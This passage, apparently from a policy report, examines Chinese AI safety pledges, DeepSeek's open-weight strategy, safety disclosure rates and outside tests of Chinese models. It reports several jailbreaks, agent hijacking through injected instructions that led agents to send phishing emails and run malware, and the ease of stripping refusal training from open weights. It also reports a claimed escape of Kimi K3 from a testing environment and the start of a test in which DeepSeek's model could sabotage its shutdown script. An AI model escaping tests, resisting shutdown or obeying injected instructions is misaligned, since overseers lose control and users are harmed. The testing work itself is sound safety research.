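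The draft pledge provides little support for this claim. It mentions neither recommendation algorithms nor deepfakes. Its articles on transparency and discrimination resemble parts of the later rules on recommendation algorithms, which require platforms to explain the basic workings of those algorithms. But many AI ethics statements of the time, in China and elsewhere, contained the same principles. Singer's claim rests more on the working groups' recommendations, and he does not match any of them to a specific provision. Influence is plausible, since the industry ministry helped issue both sets of rules, but the evidence shows only that the pledge and the recommendations came first.

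Even if they did shape the rules, one precedent is a weak predictor. China regulated AI so often in these years that almost any pledge would have been followed by some rule on a related subject. Judging how well AIIA's pledges predict law would also require knowing how many pledges were not followed by a rule and how many rules had no pledge before them.

The precedent gives a rough idea of timing, since its rules took effect about 33 and 43 months after the 2019 draft. At the same pace, rules based on the December 2024 pledge would arrive between September 2027 and the summer of 2028, so their absence at the end of 2026 is weak evidence either way. Rules that kept to the pledge's content would require companies to set up safety teams, test models and protect data, but not to withhold a dangerous model.

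### The disclosures and the revised text of July 2025

In July 2025, CAICT and AIIA opened a website describing how companies were carrying out the six commitments. Eighteen companies contributed, and the site presents 43 practices on subjects such as safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic and lacking detail on what individual companies did. CAICT's 2026 report gives the same totals but does not name the eighteen companies. If all eighteen were signatories, four of the 22 signatories had not contributed.

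Examples elsewhere in that report suggest what CAICT regards as good practice. China Mobile has issued internal guidance on AI risks, and iFlytek checks its code and tries to break into its own training platform and administrative tools. These are sensible precautions for any technology company, but they do not help anyone judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

The disclosures were also self-reported. In July 2025, CAICT said it would use testing, verification and further disclosures to put the commitments into practice. In its report six months later, CAICT still treated testing whether companies' disclosures were true as future work.

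On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the release of a revised text, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. CAICT's announcement includes the full text in Chinese and English. The first five commitments are almost unchanged. The sixth now includes assessing how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and preventing abuse in "high-risk scenarios". The text defines neither phrase, but Yu may have had chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in mind, since he warned at the same session that advanced AI could be misused for them.

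The new wording is stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control. In the 2024 version, companies promised research into "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, but the revised version drops that passage. It still has no thresholds and no promise to halt. Companies still promise to take appropriate measures when they release models openly, but the revised version still does not specify them.

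A new seventh commitment is to take part in international discussions of AI safety and share experience of identifying, assessing and controlling risks. It does not require companies to admit foreign testers or give them access to a model. The revised text was partly meant for foreign readers. Its Chinese preamble describes self-discipline as important for winning the trust of society, while the English version has "the trust of the international community". According to CAICT's announcement, foreign participants at the conference praised Chinese companies' work on the commitments.

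AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round of commitments, which would suggest that China's best-known developer had backed away from its promises. A reader objected that the second round was only a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was implementing the original pledge.

CAICT's text resolves part of the disagreement. The members of CnAISDA launched the framework, and the association's founding members were universities, laboratories and think tanks. The published text has no list of company signatories, so DeepSeek's absence from it does not show that the company refused to sign. CAICT said it would work with "the signatory companies" to carry out the framework, apparently meaning those that had signed the original pledge, as DeepSeek had. But the document is a revised set of commitments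 in the same form as the first, so the reader was wrong to call it a work plan.

It is uncertain whether DeepSeek was among the eighteen companies that made disclosures. According to the reader, it was, but CAICT's report gives only the number of companies. Whether DeepSeek made disclosures matters more for judging its conduct than its missing signature, because the disclosures were the first public sign of whether companies had acted on the pledge.

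### The agent pacts of 2026

The next pledges concerned particular products. In July 2026, the China Internet Association, an industry body, released a pact on how AI agents collect, process and use personal data. An agent that books a journey or answers email may need access to a user's accounts, messages and payment details, and can therefore expose far more private information than a chatbot. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies were the first to sign, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

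The pact attracted almost twice as many companies as the original AIIA pledge, but it addressed a narrower problem. TechNode's account mentions no outside audit. Binding rules were having a more visible effect at the time. ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to shut down some agent features of Doubao and Qwen on 15 July, when China's rules on human-like AI services took effect.

On 4 November 2026, CAICT and nineteen other bodies issued a broader convention on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent took part, as did Xiaomi, which had not signed the AIIA commitments. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. Four cover trust and verification, security, governance and user protection. The other four would build the market for agents through shared infrastructure, compatibility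 between companies' systems, wider use in industry and easier access.

The Wuzhen convention comes closer than the earlier pledges to providing for outside checks. The founding companies agreed to let industry associations and the public oversee their development of agents. An association could in principle examine systems that a company would not show to its competitors or customers. ChinaTechNews reports no right to inspect models, duty to publish test results or penalty for refusing. If AIIA is one of the associations, CAICT would be helping to supervise a convention that it led. Neither agent pact, as reported, gives a foreign or international body any role in checking compliance.

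## 2025: DeepSeek's open weights and the state's support for them

On 20 January 2025, less than four weeks after signing the AIIA commitments, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It released them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, and its release shook stock markets around the world. Within a month, Liang Wenfeng had met China's president. Chinese leaders later endorsed open release, which DeepSeek was already practising. Neither the Seoul nor the AIIA commitments addressed in detail the control that developers lose over their models through open release.

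### Why DeepSeek publishes its models

High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek's research, had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, more than any other Chinese company outside the technology giants. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

Liang thought that keeping a model secret gave only a temporary lead, since OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He believed DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that kept learning how to innovate. He said that the company lost nothing by publishing, that researchers took pride in seeing others follow their work, and that the respect this earned made people want to join DeepSeek. He was hiring mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from top Chinese universities, and Fortune (2025)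 reported that he paid salaries comparable to ByteDance's. When Waves asked whether DeepSeek would later close its models, as OpenAI and Mistral had done, Liang said it would not. He wanted other companies to build products on its models while DeepSeek concentrated on research.

DeepSeek's low prices resulted from that research. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, had a new design for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the rest of a text. The new design needed 5 to 13 percent as much memory as the usual design. Waves put the cost of running V2 at 1 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), about one-seventieth of the cost of running OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu cut the price of an entry-level model five days later. ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang said that he had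 not meant to start a price war and that DeepSeek still made a small profit.

He gave a longer account on 20 May 2026, when he spoke for about four hours to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A transcript leaked in July. Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) reproduces it with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it, and that names and figures may be wrong because software transcribed the recording. The main points also appear in Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which relies on the state-owned outlet Yicai. Reuters reports that Liang expected to keep the most advanced models open and saw no conflict between openness and income. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that the company suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread. The transcript is probably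 genuine in substance, since DeepSeek would have been less likely to react that way to invented remarks.

In 2024 Liang had said that publishing cost nothing, but in 2026 he described it as giving up profit in exchange for other benefits. According to *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of his remarks by the Chinese outlet elsewhere, the benefits were a sense of achievement among staff, a more united company and goodwill from other developers and the public. iFeng Finance's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports that he also said DeepSeek would not publish a weaker model while keeping a stronger one for itself. He was not worried about rivals using DeepSeek's models. He argued that start-ups lacked the money and the will for frontier research, and that large companies had the money but were badly organised for it.

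Safety played little part in either account. ChinaTalk noted in its introduction to the 2024 interview that DeepSeek's mission statement did not mention safety. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* found that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours with investors, though an investor meeting is an unlikely place to dwell on them. Still, Liang attached no safety condition to his promise to keep the strongest models open. DeepSeek added one only in December 2026, in the policy reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

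### How giving weights away can pay

DeepSeek earns nothing when a business downloads R1 and runs it on its own computers. Many Chinese companies and government bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their internal systems in 2025, and ChinaTalk points out that the MIT licence let them do so for free. Inc. Russia notes that cloud companies can also sell access to R1 without sharing the income with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's revenue therefore has to come from customers who choose its API even though they could get the same model elsewhere.

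Liang's solution was to run the models more cheaply than anyone else could. According to Huxiu's transcript, DeepSeek sets its API prices to recover the cost of the hardware in ten months, and other hosts cannot make a profit at those prices. At that rate, a server that lasted five years would earn six times its purchase price, before electricity and staff. kuber.studio's *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, a blog post about the leaked talk, suggests that Liang gives up less through his restraint than it seems, because export controls already limit how many chips he can buy. A weakness of the approach is that customers can switch to another host of the same model if DeepSeek lacks the chips to serve everyone.

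Open weights also reach customers that a Chinese API would not. A foreign bank that refused to send documents to a server in China could still run DeepSeek's model in its own data centre. In its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek lists user control of data and less dependence on one provider as advantages of local use, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). Foreign users also supply the chips, which helps DeepSeek because it cannot buy enough of its own. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, a BMW representative praised the low cost of Chinese models and said that his company had adopted Qwen and DeepSeek. Ma and Zhang (2026) reported the remark in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, published in the Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in printing such praise.

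The benefits of releasing open models differ by developer. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a European think tank's report on open models, notes that a developer may give away one product to raise demand for others. That motive fits Alibaba, which can rent cloud computing to Qwen users, better than it fits DeepSeek, which has little else to sell. Cheap open models also force rivals to lower their prices, which hurts a start-up that depends on API fees more than it hurts Tencent or ByteDance, which also earn money from games and advertising.

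DeepSeek was slow to earn much from its popularity. In February 2025 the company calculated that its service could bring in 562,027 dollars a day, a margin of 545 percent over cost. The calculation was theoretical because it applied R1's full price to all use of DeepSeek's models, including the free app, though ChinaTalk treats the result as money earned. At that rate, DeepSeek would have brought in about 205 million dollars in a year. Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, puts its actual 2025 revenue at about 7 million.

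DeepSeek's revenue then rose quickly, partly because it raised prices in late summer. Sacra gives revenue of 475 million yuan (70.7 million dollars) for the first seven months of 2026 and estimates that by September DeepSeek was earning a billion dollars a year. The price increases contrast with one of Liang's stories from May, in which his staff cheered when DeepSeek cut a model's price to a quarter of its previous level, but they suggest that a developer can publish its weights and still raise its prices.

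Even so, API fees did not pay for DeepSeek's research. The Information reported that DeepSeek raised outside money in 2026 because it was alarmed by Claude Mythos, a powerful model from the American developer Anthropic. The first round brought in more than 50 billion yuan, over a hundred times DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months of the year. According to a Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026), Liang contributed 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the state AI fund 1 billion. Liang told the investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", in the translation published by The Low Down. He cannot have meant this literally, since the state fund invested in the same round, but its share was only about 2 percent. DeepSeek's open releases have depended far more on private money than on state money.

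### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Most tools for overseeing a model depend on someone controlling the computers it runs on. When the developer hosts the model, it has that control and a government can order it to act, but when the weights are open, control passes to whoever has a copy.

| Tool | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer can test before launch and again whenever it changes the model | The developer has one chance to stop a release, and must test the model without its online filters and consider what retraining could do |
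| Usage logs | The developer can keep records and search them for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing; each person or company running a copy decides whether to keep records |
| Blocking a user | The developer can close an account, though the user may open another | The developer cannot block anyone who has a copy |
| Patching a flaw | The developer can correct the model for all its users at once | The developer can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one |
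| Recalling the model | The developer can switch it off | The developer can delete its own download page, but other copies remain |

A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, because they are ordinary computer files. Thousands of people may download them within days, and some will upload them again elsewhere. If the developer discovers a month later that the model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, it can warn people and take down its own copy, but it cannot find or disable the others. A licence that forbids misuse only gives the developer grounds to sue somebody it can identify, and the MIT licence contains no such ban.

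The safeguards in the published files are also fairly easy to remove. A hosted chatbot usually has filters on the developer's servers that check requests and answers, as well as a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. A downloaded copy does not automatically include the filters, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out, but the refusal training does come with the weights.

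That training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. During safety training, the developer shows the model many dangerous requests and adjusts its weights until it is likely to refuse them. Someone with a copy can reverse this by collecting examples in which the model answers such requests and adjusting the weights until it is likely to comply. This takes far less data and computing power than building the model did, because it only changes how the model responds. CFG describes the cost and effort as minimal. It also cites research showing that retraining a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken its safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the change.

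Developers can make retraining less useful by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, since retraining cannot easily bring out knowledge the model never learned. But a determined user may be able to supply some of the missing material. Leaving it out may also make the model worse at legitimate biology or security work, and so less appealing to the researchers whom open release is meant to attract.

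Regulators keep some control over companies that run open models for others. China's filing rules let Beijing keep most of its control over public chatbots at home even when models are released openly, and other governments could impose similar duties on hosts in their own territory. Neither approach covers people who run a model privately.

Safety standards also differ between developers. CFG compares Anthropic, which in 2025 warned that its Opus 4 model might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with DeepSeek, which published an updated R1 that scored higher on some general benchmarks. CFG infers that one company can withhold a model for safety reasons while another gives away something similar. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic did release Opus 4 as a hosted model, and a general benchmark is little evidence of skill with pathogens, as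 CFG partly concedes. But CFG is right that if one developer publishes a dangerous model, the restraint of the others loses much of its value.

### The case that open models are easier to check

Defenders of open release argue that it improves oversight because anyone can examine the model. A researcher who studies a hosted model depends on the developer for access, sees only its answers and may find that the developer has changed it since the last test. With open weights, the researcher can repeat a test on exactly the same model, look at what happens inside it and remove its safeguards to see the worst it could do, all without the developer's permission. In its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek cites outside scrutiny as a reason for publishing weights, according to 观察者网. Outside testers have examined DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models in this way.

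A company that runs an open model on its own machines can also use it to investigate a break-in without sending evidence to an outside AI provider or risking that the provider cuts off its access halfway through. Hugging Face, the American company whose site hosts a large share of the world's open models, used GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, after an intrusion into its systems in July 2026. The episode is good evidence that open Chinese models can help defenders, including American ones. It is weaker evidence that openness makes the models themselves safe, since using a model for security work is different from checking it for dangers.

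The main weakness of outside inspection is that it happens after the weights are published. Researchers who discover a dangerous ability can warn everyone, but attackers already have the model. Inspection also requires skilled people and, for the largest models, expensive computers. Published weights do not come with the training data, so outsiders may struggle to explain why a model behaves as it does.

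Open models have so far usually trailed the best closed ones, which gives governments some warning of what is coming. CFG cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, an American research group, that the lag was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. During that time, software companies can fix weaknesses that a closed model has proved able to exploit. A shorter lag leaves them less time to do so, and Liang told investors that he hoped to cut DeepSeek's lag behind the American leaders to six months or even three.

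Open weights give foreign governments part of what an inspection agreement would, because a British or American safety institute can test a published Chinese model without Beijing's permission. The institute still cannot examine models that developers are training or using internally, and it cannot delay a release.

### How the state took up open source

China's leaders had noticed DeepSeek before R1 became famous. On the day R1 was released, Liang attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang, along with academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies. He was invited to share his opinions on government policy, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. On 17 February he was among the entrepreneurs who met Xi Jinping. R1's success cannot explain the invitation from Li, since the symposium took place on release day. DeepSeek's earlier models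 are a more likely reason. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) places both meetings in the weeks after R1's release, but this is right only for the meeting with Xi.

Singer and colleagues write that after R1 the government increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth, encouraged its use across the country and kept working to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, let the country take part in international discussions of catastrophic risk without imposing binding safety requirements that might make its developers less competitive. Open release suited this policy because it spread Chinese models quickly at home and gave foreign users a reason to adopt them even while China was short of advanced chips.

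The endorsement became part of China's diplomacy in July 2025, when Li presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. The plan supports cross-border open-source communities and the sharing of technical resources, but it also calls for safety guidelines for those communities and endorses the free flow of only non-sensitive technology. Beijing could therefore decide later that some models were too sensitive to share.

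At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi encouraged open source and sharing as a way to promote innovation and industry, according to Ma and Zhang. He also said that AI must be secure and always remain under human control, and he urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far. That last remark was probably aimed at American restrictions on technology exports. Ma and Zhang do not report him explaining how a developer could keep control of a model after publishing it.

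China's own technical bodies had already identified parts of this problem. The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, from the standards committee TC260, warned that a flaw in a foundation model can pass to models built from it. Open weights make such reuse easier and a flaw harder to correct everywhere it has spread. CAICT has conceded that open models are hard to protect. The framework's third version, as reported by Actualno, warns about models that resist being switched off. This warning applies especially to open models, because their developers have no way to switch them off once they are published.

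The warnings are compatible with the political support as long as officials believe that only a few models are dangerous enough to withhold. But none of the warnings was binding, and China's filing rules did not cover the publication of weights abroad. In 2025, CFG had asked whether Beijing might eventually restrict open release to protect its strategic interests, and in the second half of 2026 the Commerce Ministry began moving toward requiring licences to export the strongest models. Until then, developers had a clear endorsement from the country's leaders for publishing their weights and little legal reason not to.

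### Why open release pulls in two directions

Open release gives Beijing a reason to resist international rules that require developers to keep control of their weights. If a treaty required every developer to be able to identify its users and shut down a dangerous model, OpenAI and Anthropic could largely comply with the systems they already use for their hosted products. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot would have to stop publishing the models concerned, and China would lose one of its cheapest ways of winning users abroad. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that such a rule served American companies as much as safety.

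This objection does not apply to every form of external oversight. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities and then publish it if the results are acceptable. A rule that required such tests, or let foreign experts repeat them, would delay releases and might expose trade secrets, but developers could still publish the weights of most models.

The same releases also give other countries a stronger reason to demand oversight. A government worried about DeepSeek's chatbot can block the app, but that doesn't stop people from using copies of the weights. Someone in Brazil could use a Chinese model to attack a hospital in Germany, and neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government could stop it. The German government would then have a direct interest in what DeepSeek had tested before releasing the weights, even if it cared little about Chinese AI services inside China.

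Foreign demand for control varies, though. Companies and governments that run Qwen or DeepSeek on their own computers benefit from open release and might oppose rules that took future versions away. Poorer countries that cannot train a frontier model or pay American prices would lose the most from such rules, and Beijing seeks their support at the United Nations. Open weights can therefore win China allies against strict controls, but they can also make its models more worrying to governments that fear misuse. Testing before release would ease much of that fear with little burden on the countries that rely on the models, but only if governments outside China trusted the testers.

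## 2025 and 2026: what companies disclosed and what outside testers found

Release notes and technical papers show which safety results a Chinese AI company published, but it may have run other tests and kept the results to itself. Critics often conflate publishing no safety results with running no safety tests or releasing an unsafe model. Finding out whether a model is unsafe requires testing it, and since 2025 American and British government institutes, several security firms and a safety group in Beijing have tested Chinese models.

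### The SemiAnalysis count

In autumn 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian firm that sells research on chips and AI, counted the safety disclosures of the eight main developers and StepFun. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine models, or 1.1 percent, had a result published at or before launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure at all. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result.

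Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes the method in more detail. The researchers searched model cards (developers' descriptions of their models), release notes and technical reports for figures or substantive findings about a named model. These could cover subjects such as harmful answers, privacy, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse). The researchers did not count general statements that a company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe.

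The researchers also counted each size and version separately and did not extend a main model's result to the others, which lowers the percentage. A company that published a thorough test of its best model, then released nine smaller versions without separate results, would score 10 percent. Companies also name and divide their versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against ranking them by these figures. The total combines 741 models meant for products with 116 research models, and it starts in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. One percentage for the whole period can't show whether companies disclosed more after they signed the AIIA commitments.

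The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous abilities in all three of cyberattack, biology and loss of control. This finding is harder to dismiss, because a single such model would have disproved it, however many small versions the companies had released.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but they also release many smaller models, and their percentage under the same rules is unknown. The closest substitute is the set of grades in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

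| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies and France's Mistral failed on risk assessment. Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms. That pattern fits the filing rules' focus on forbidden content. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI. Its grades partly measure disclosure, because it can give little credit for work that a company keeps private.

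### What developers and state-linked laboratories published

DeepSeek's paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, includes one of the most detailed sets of safety results from a Chinese developer. DeepSeek's researchers compared R1's safety with that of other companies' models on public benchmarks and in-house tests. They rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when the model ran behind DeepSeek's "risk control system", which screens users' prompts and the model's answers.

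R1 did worse against jailbreaking. DeepSeek's technical papers put the rate of successful jailbreaks at up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, an article in the China Media Project's newsletter Lingua Sinica. DeepSeek claimed that its risk control system solved the problem, but downloaded copies of R1 do not include that system.

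The *Nature* paper appeared eight months after R1, so a business that adopted the model in January 2025 had to decide without it. DeepSeek still deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering number, which Lingua Sinica then used to argue that China lags on a basic safety problem. Companies that published no results gave critics no such number to quote. As long as publication is optional, companies have a reason to withhold bad results.

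Laboratories close to the state have been more willing than the developers to publish tests for severe risks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab applied the framework it had written with Concordia AI to about twenty Chinese and Western models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the study of about a hundred pages in his newsletter, Import AI, as thorough and its findings as similar to those of Western researchers. The lab judged that no model had crossed its red lines, but most reached its lower, yellow warning level for persuasion and manipulation. It could not rule out that most had also reached the yellow level for biological and chemical risks.

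The study shows that Chinese researchers are skilled enough to run such tests and free to publish the results. Customers can learn little from it about a model released the following year, and it would not have raised SemiAnalysis's count, which relied on documents that accompany a model.

CAICT also tests models, but outsiders learn less from its work. It published its first safety evaluations in April 2024, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. In July 2025 it rated the risks of fifteen DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models (Ding, *ChinAI #351*), but it gives most of its results without naming the models. Anonymous results can show how the industry is doing, but they can't help a hospital choose between two suppliers, and they put no pressure on the developer that did worst.

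### What companies may have tested in private

Chinese developers do some safety testing, because the filing rules require them to test public chatbots against question banks. It is uncertain whether they also test for the abilities that worry foreign governments, such as helping with a pathogen or a network attack.

DeepSeek says it does some testing beyond the legal minimum. According to Arab48, the company describes safety evaluations, red-teaming and an internal risk management system in a public document about how it trains its models. SemiAnalysis excluded general statements like this one, which gives no result that a reader could connect to a model.

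*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an anonymous source who said that DeepSeek tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release but does not mention the tests. The post argues that China should pass binding rules at least as strong as California's, so its author had no obvious wish to flatter DeepSeek. Still, a second-hand claim from one anonymous source is weak evidence, and it concerns only one of the nine companies.

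The disclosure figures are good evidence of what companies publish, but almost nothing can be inferred from them about whether companies ran tests. A company might publish no results on biological weapons because it never ran the test, or because it found that its open model gives some help and worried that publishing this would attract malicious users and alarm foreign regulators. No Chinese rule requires companies to publish such a finding.

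### The American and British government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, published its first large study of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

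Using a common jailbreaking technique, the testers got R1-0528, which they considered DeepSeek's most secure model, to respond to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. They also tried to hijack AI agents by giving them malicious instructions that conflicted with the user's task. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

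CAISI had an interest in this outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and its parent, the Commerce Department, promotes American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the study as proof that "American AI dominates". Some of the other findings, such as the higher cost of using DeepSeek's models and their tendency to repeat Communist Party narratives, had more to do with that message than with safety. The choice of rivals and benchmarks may also have favoured American companies.

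The jailbreaking result is probably still broadly correct. A slightly unfair choice of questions could not explain a gap between 94 and 8 percent, and DeepSeek's own figures also showed a weakness against jailbreaking. One of the American models, gpt-oss, also has open weights, so CAISI was not simply comparing open models with closed ones.

By 2026 the American and British testers had turned mainly to cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, AISI used 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, on which GLM-5.2 came closest to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was somewhat longer in simulated multi-step attacks.

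CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, similar to those of Opus 4.6, but was well behind the best closed American models.

The two institutes then examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July and updated it on 12 August.

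One test measured how far a model could get in turning a known flaw into a working attack. It used 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

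The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about twenty machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They noted that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that it included a deliberately planted route to the target.

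K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores compare the models' abilities, not their safeguards. The assessment was preliminary. The institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and none of the tests covered biology.

British involvement in the work makes it less likely that American commercial interests shaped the result, though a finding that Chinese models lag was welcome in Washington. The finding is somewhat reassuring about K3, since a model well behind the frontier adds less to what skilled attackers can already do, but it is less reassuring about K3's successors. Moonshot was about to publish the weights of a model that had carried out one simulated attack from start to finish, and its safeguards had proved no obstacle.

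### Tests by security firms and independent groups

On 7 August 2026 an American security company, Frontier Security, claimed that K3 had broken out of a cyber-testing environment. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) describes the environment as a British government one, so readers could mistake the claim for a finding by AISI. The only assessment of K3 on the institute's list of publications is the one from July. Frontier Security blamed the model's insufficient cyber controls. An escape also depends on how secure the testing environment is, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in similar breaches.

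In July 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found a way around the safeguards of two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, after which they would discuss biological weapons and assassinations. According to Adevărul's *Un model AI dezvoltat de o companie chineză a oferit cercetătorilor informații*, a Romanian account of a BBC report, Mindgard told Moonshot about the problem on 27 July and published its findings on 12 September, leaving out the essential details of the technique. The warning came on the last day of Moonshot's planned window for publishing K3's weights.

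Moonshot responded only after the BBC asked it for comment. It then welcomed outside assessment, began an internal review and opened talks with Mindgard. According to 24 Chasa's *Китайски AI модел е дал инструкции за биологични оръжия и убийства*, which also draws on the BBC, the company told Mindgard that its models usually refused such requests in internal tests. Both accounts could be true, because a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply with a clever one.

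Mindgard showed that Kimi's safeguards failed, but it did not establish whether the answers would work in practice or help somebody make a weapon. A chatbot's answer about a pathogen may repeat a textbook, invent a procedure or give real help, and only a specialist can tell which. The firm also makes money from finding such weaknesses, so it has a commercial reason to publicise them.

In 2025, the China Media Project, which is critical of Beijing, had similar success with R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, obtaining instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. Lingua Sinica calls the instructions accurate but doesn't explain how anyone checked them. The project's staff made some of these attempts on DeepSeek's own website, where the risk control system was presumably running. OpenAI closed the testers' accounts after they tried just one of the prompts on its service.

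Other tests were more favorable to Chinese developers. Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, found that one Chinese model matched or beat Claude and GPT models on safety, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. Results vary this much partly because testers use different prompts, and partly because an open model can be run in many ways. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 both on Moonshot's service, with its filter and step-by-step reasoning on, and on another company's servers, with both off. Few people could make that comparison with a closed model. But because the filter and the reasoning changed together, a difference between the two set-ups would not show what the filter contributed.

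The most informative independent test came from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University. In October 2026 it ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves as an agent. In one of them, the model solved a series of mathematics problems on a simulated computer. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, the researchers warned the model that the next task would start a script to shut it down. The model could accept the shutdown or alter the script.

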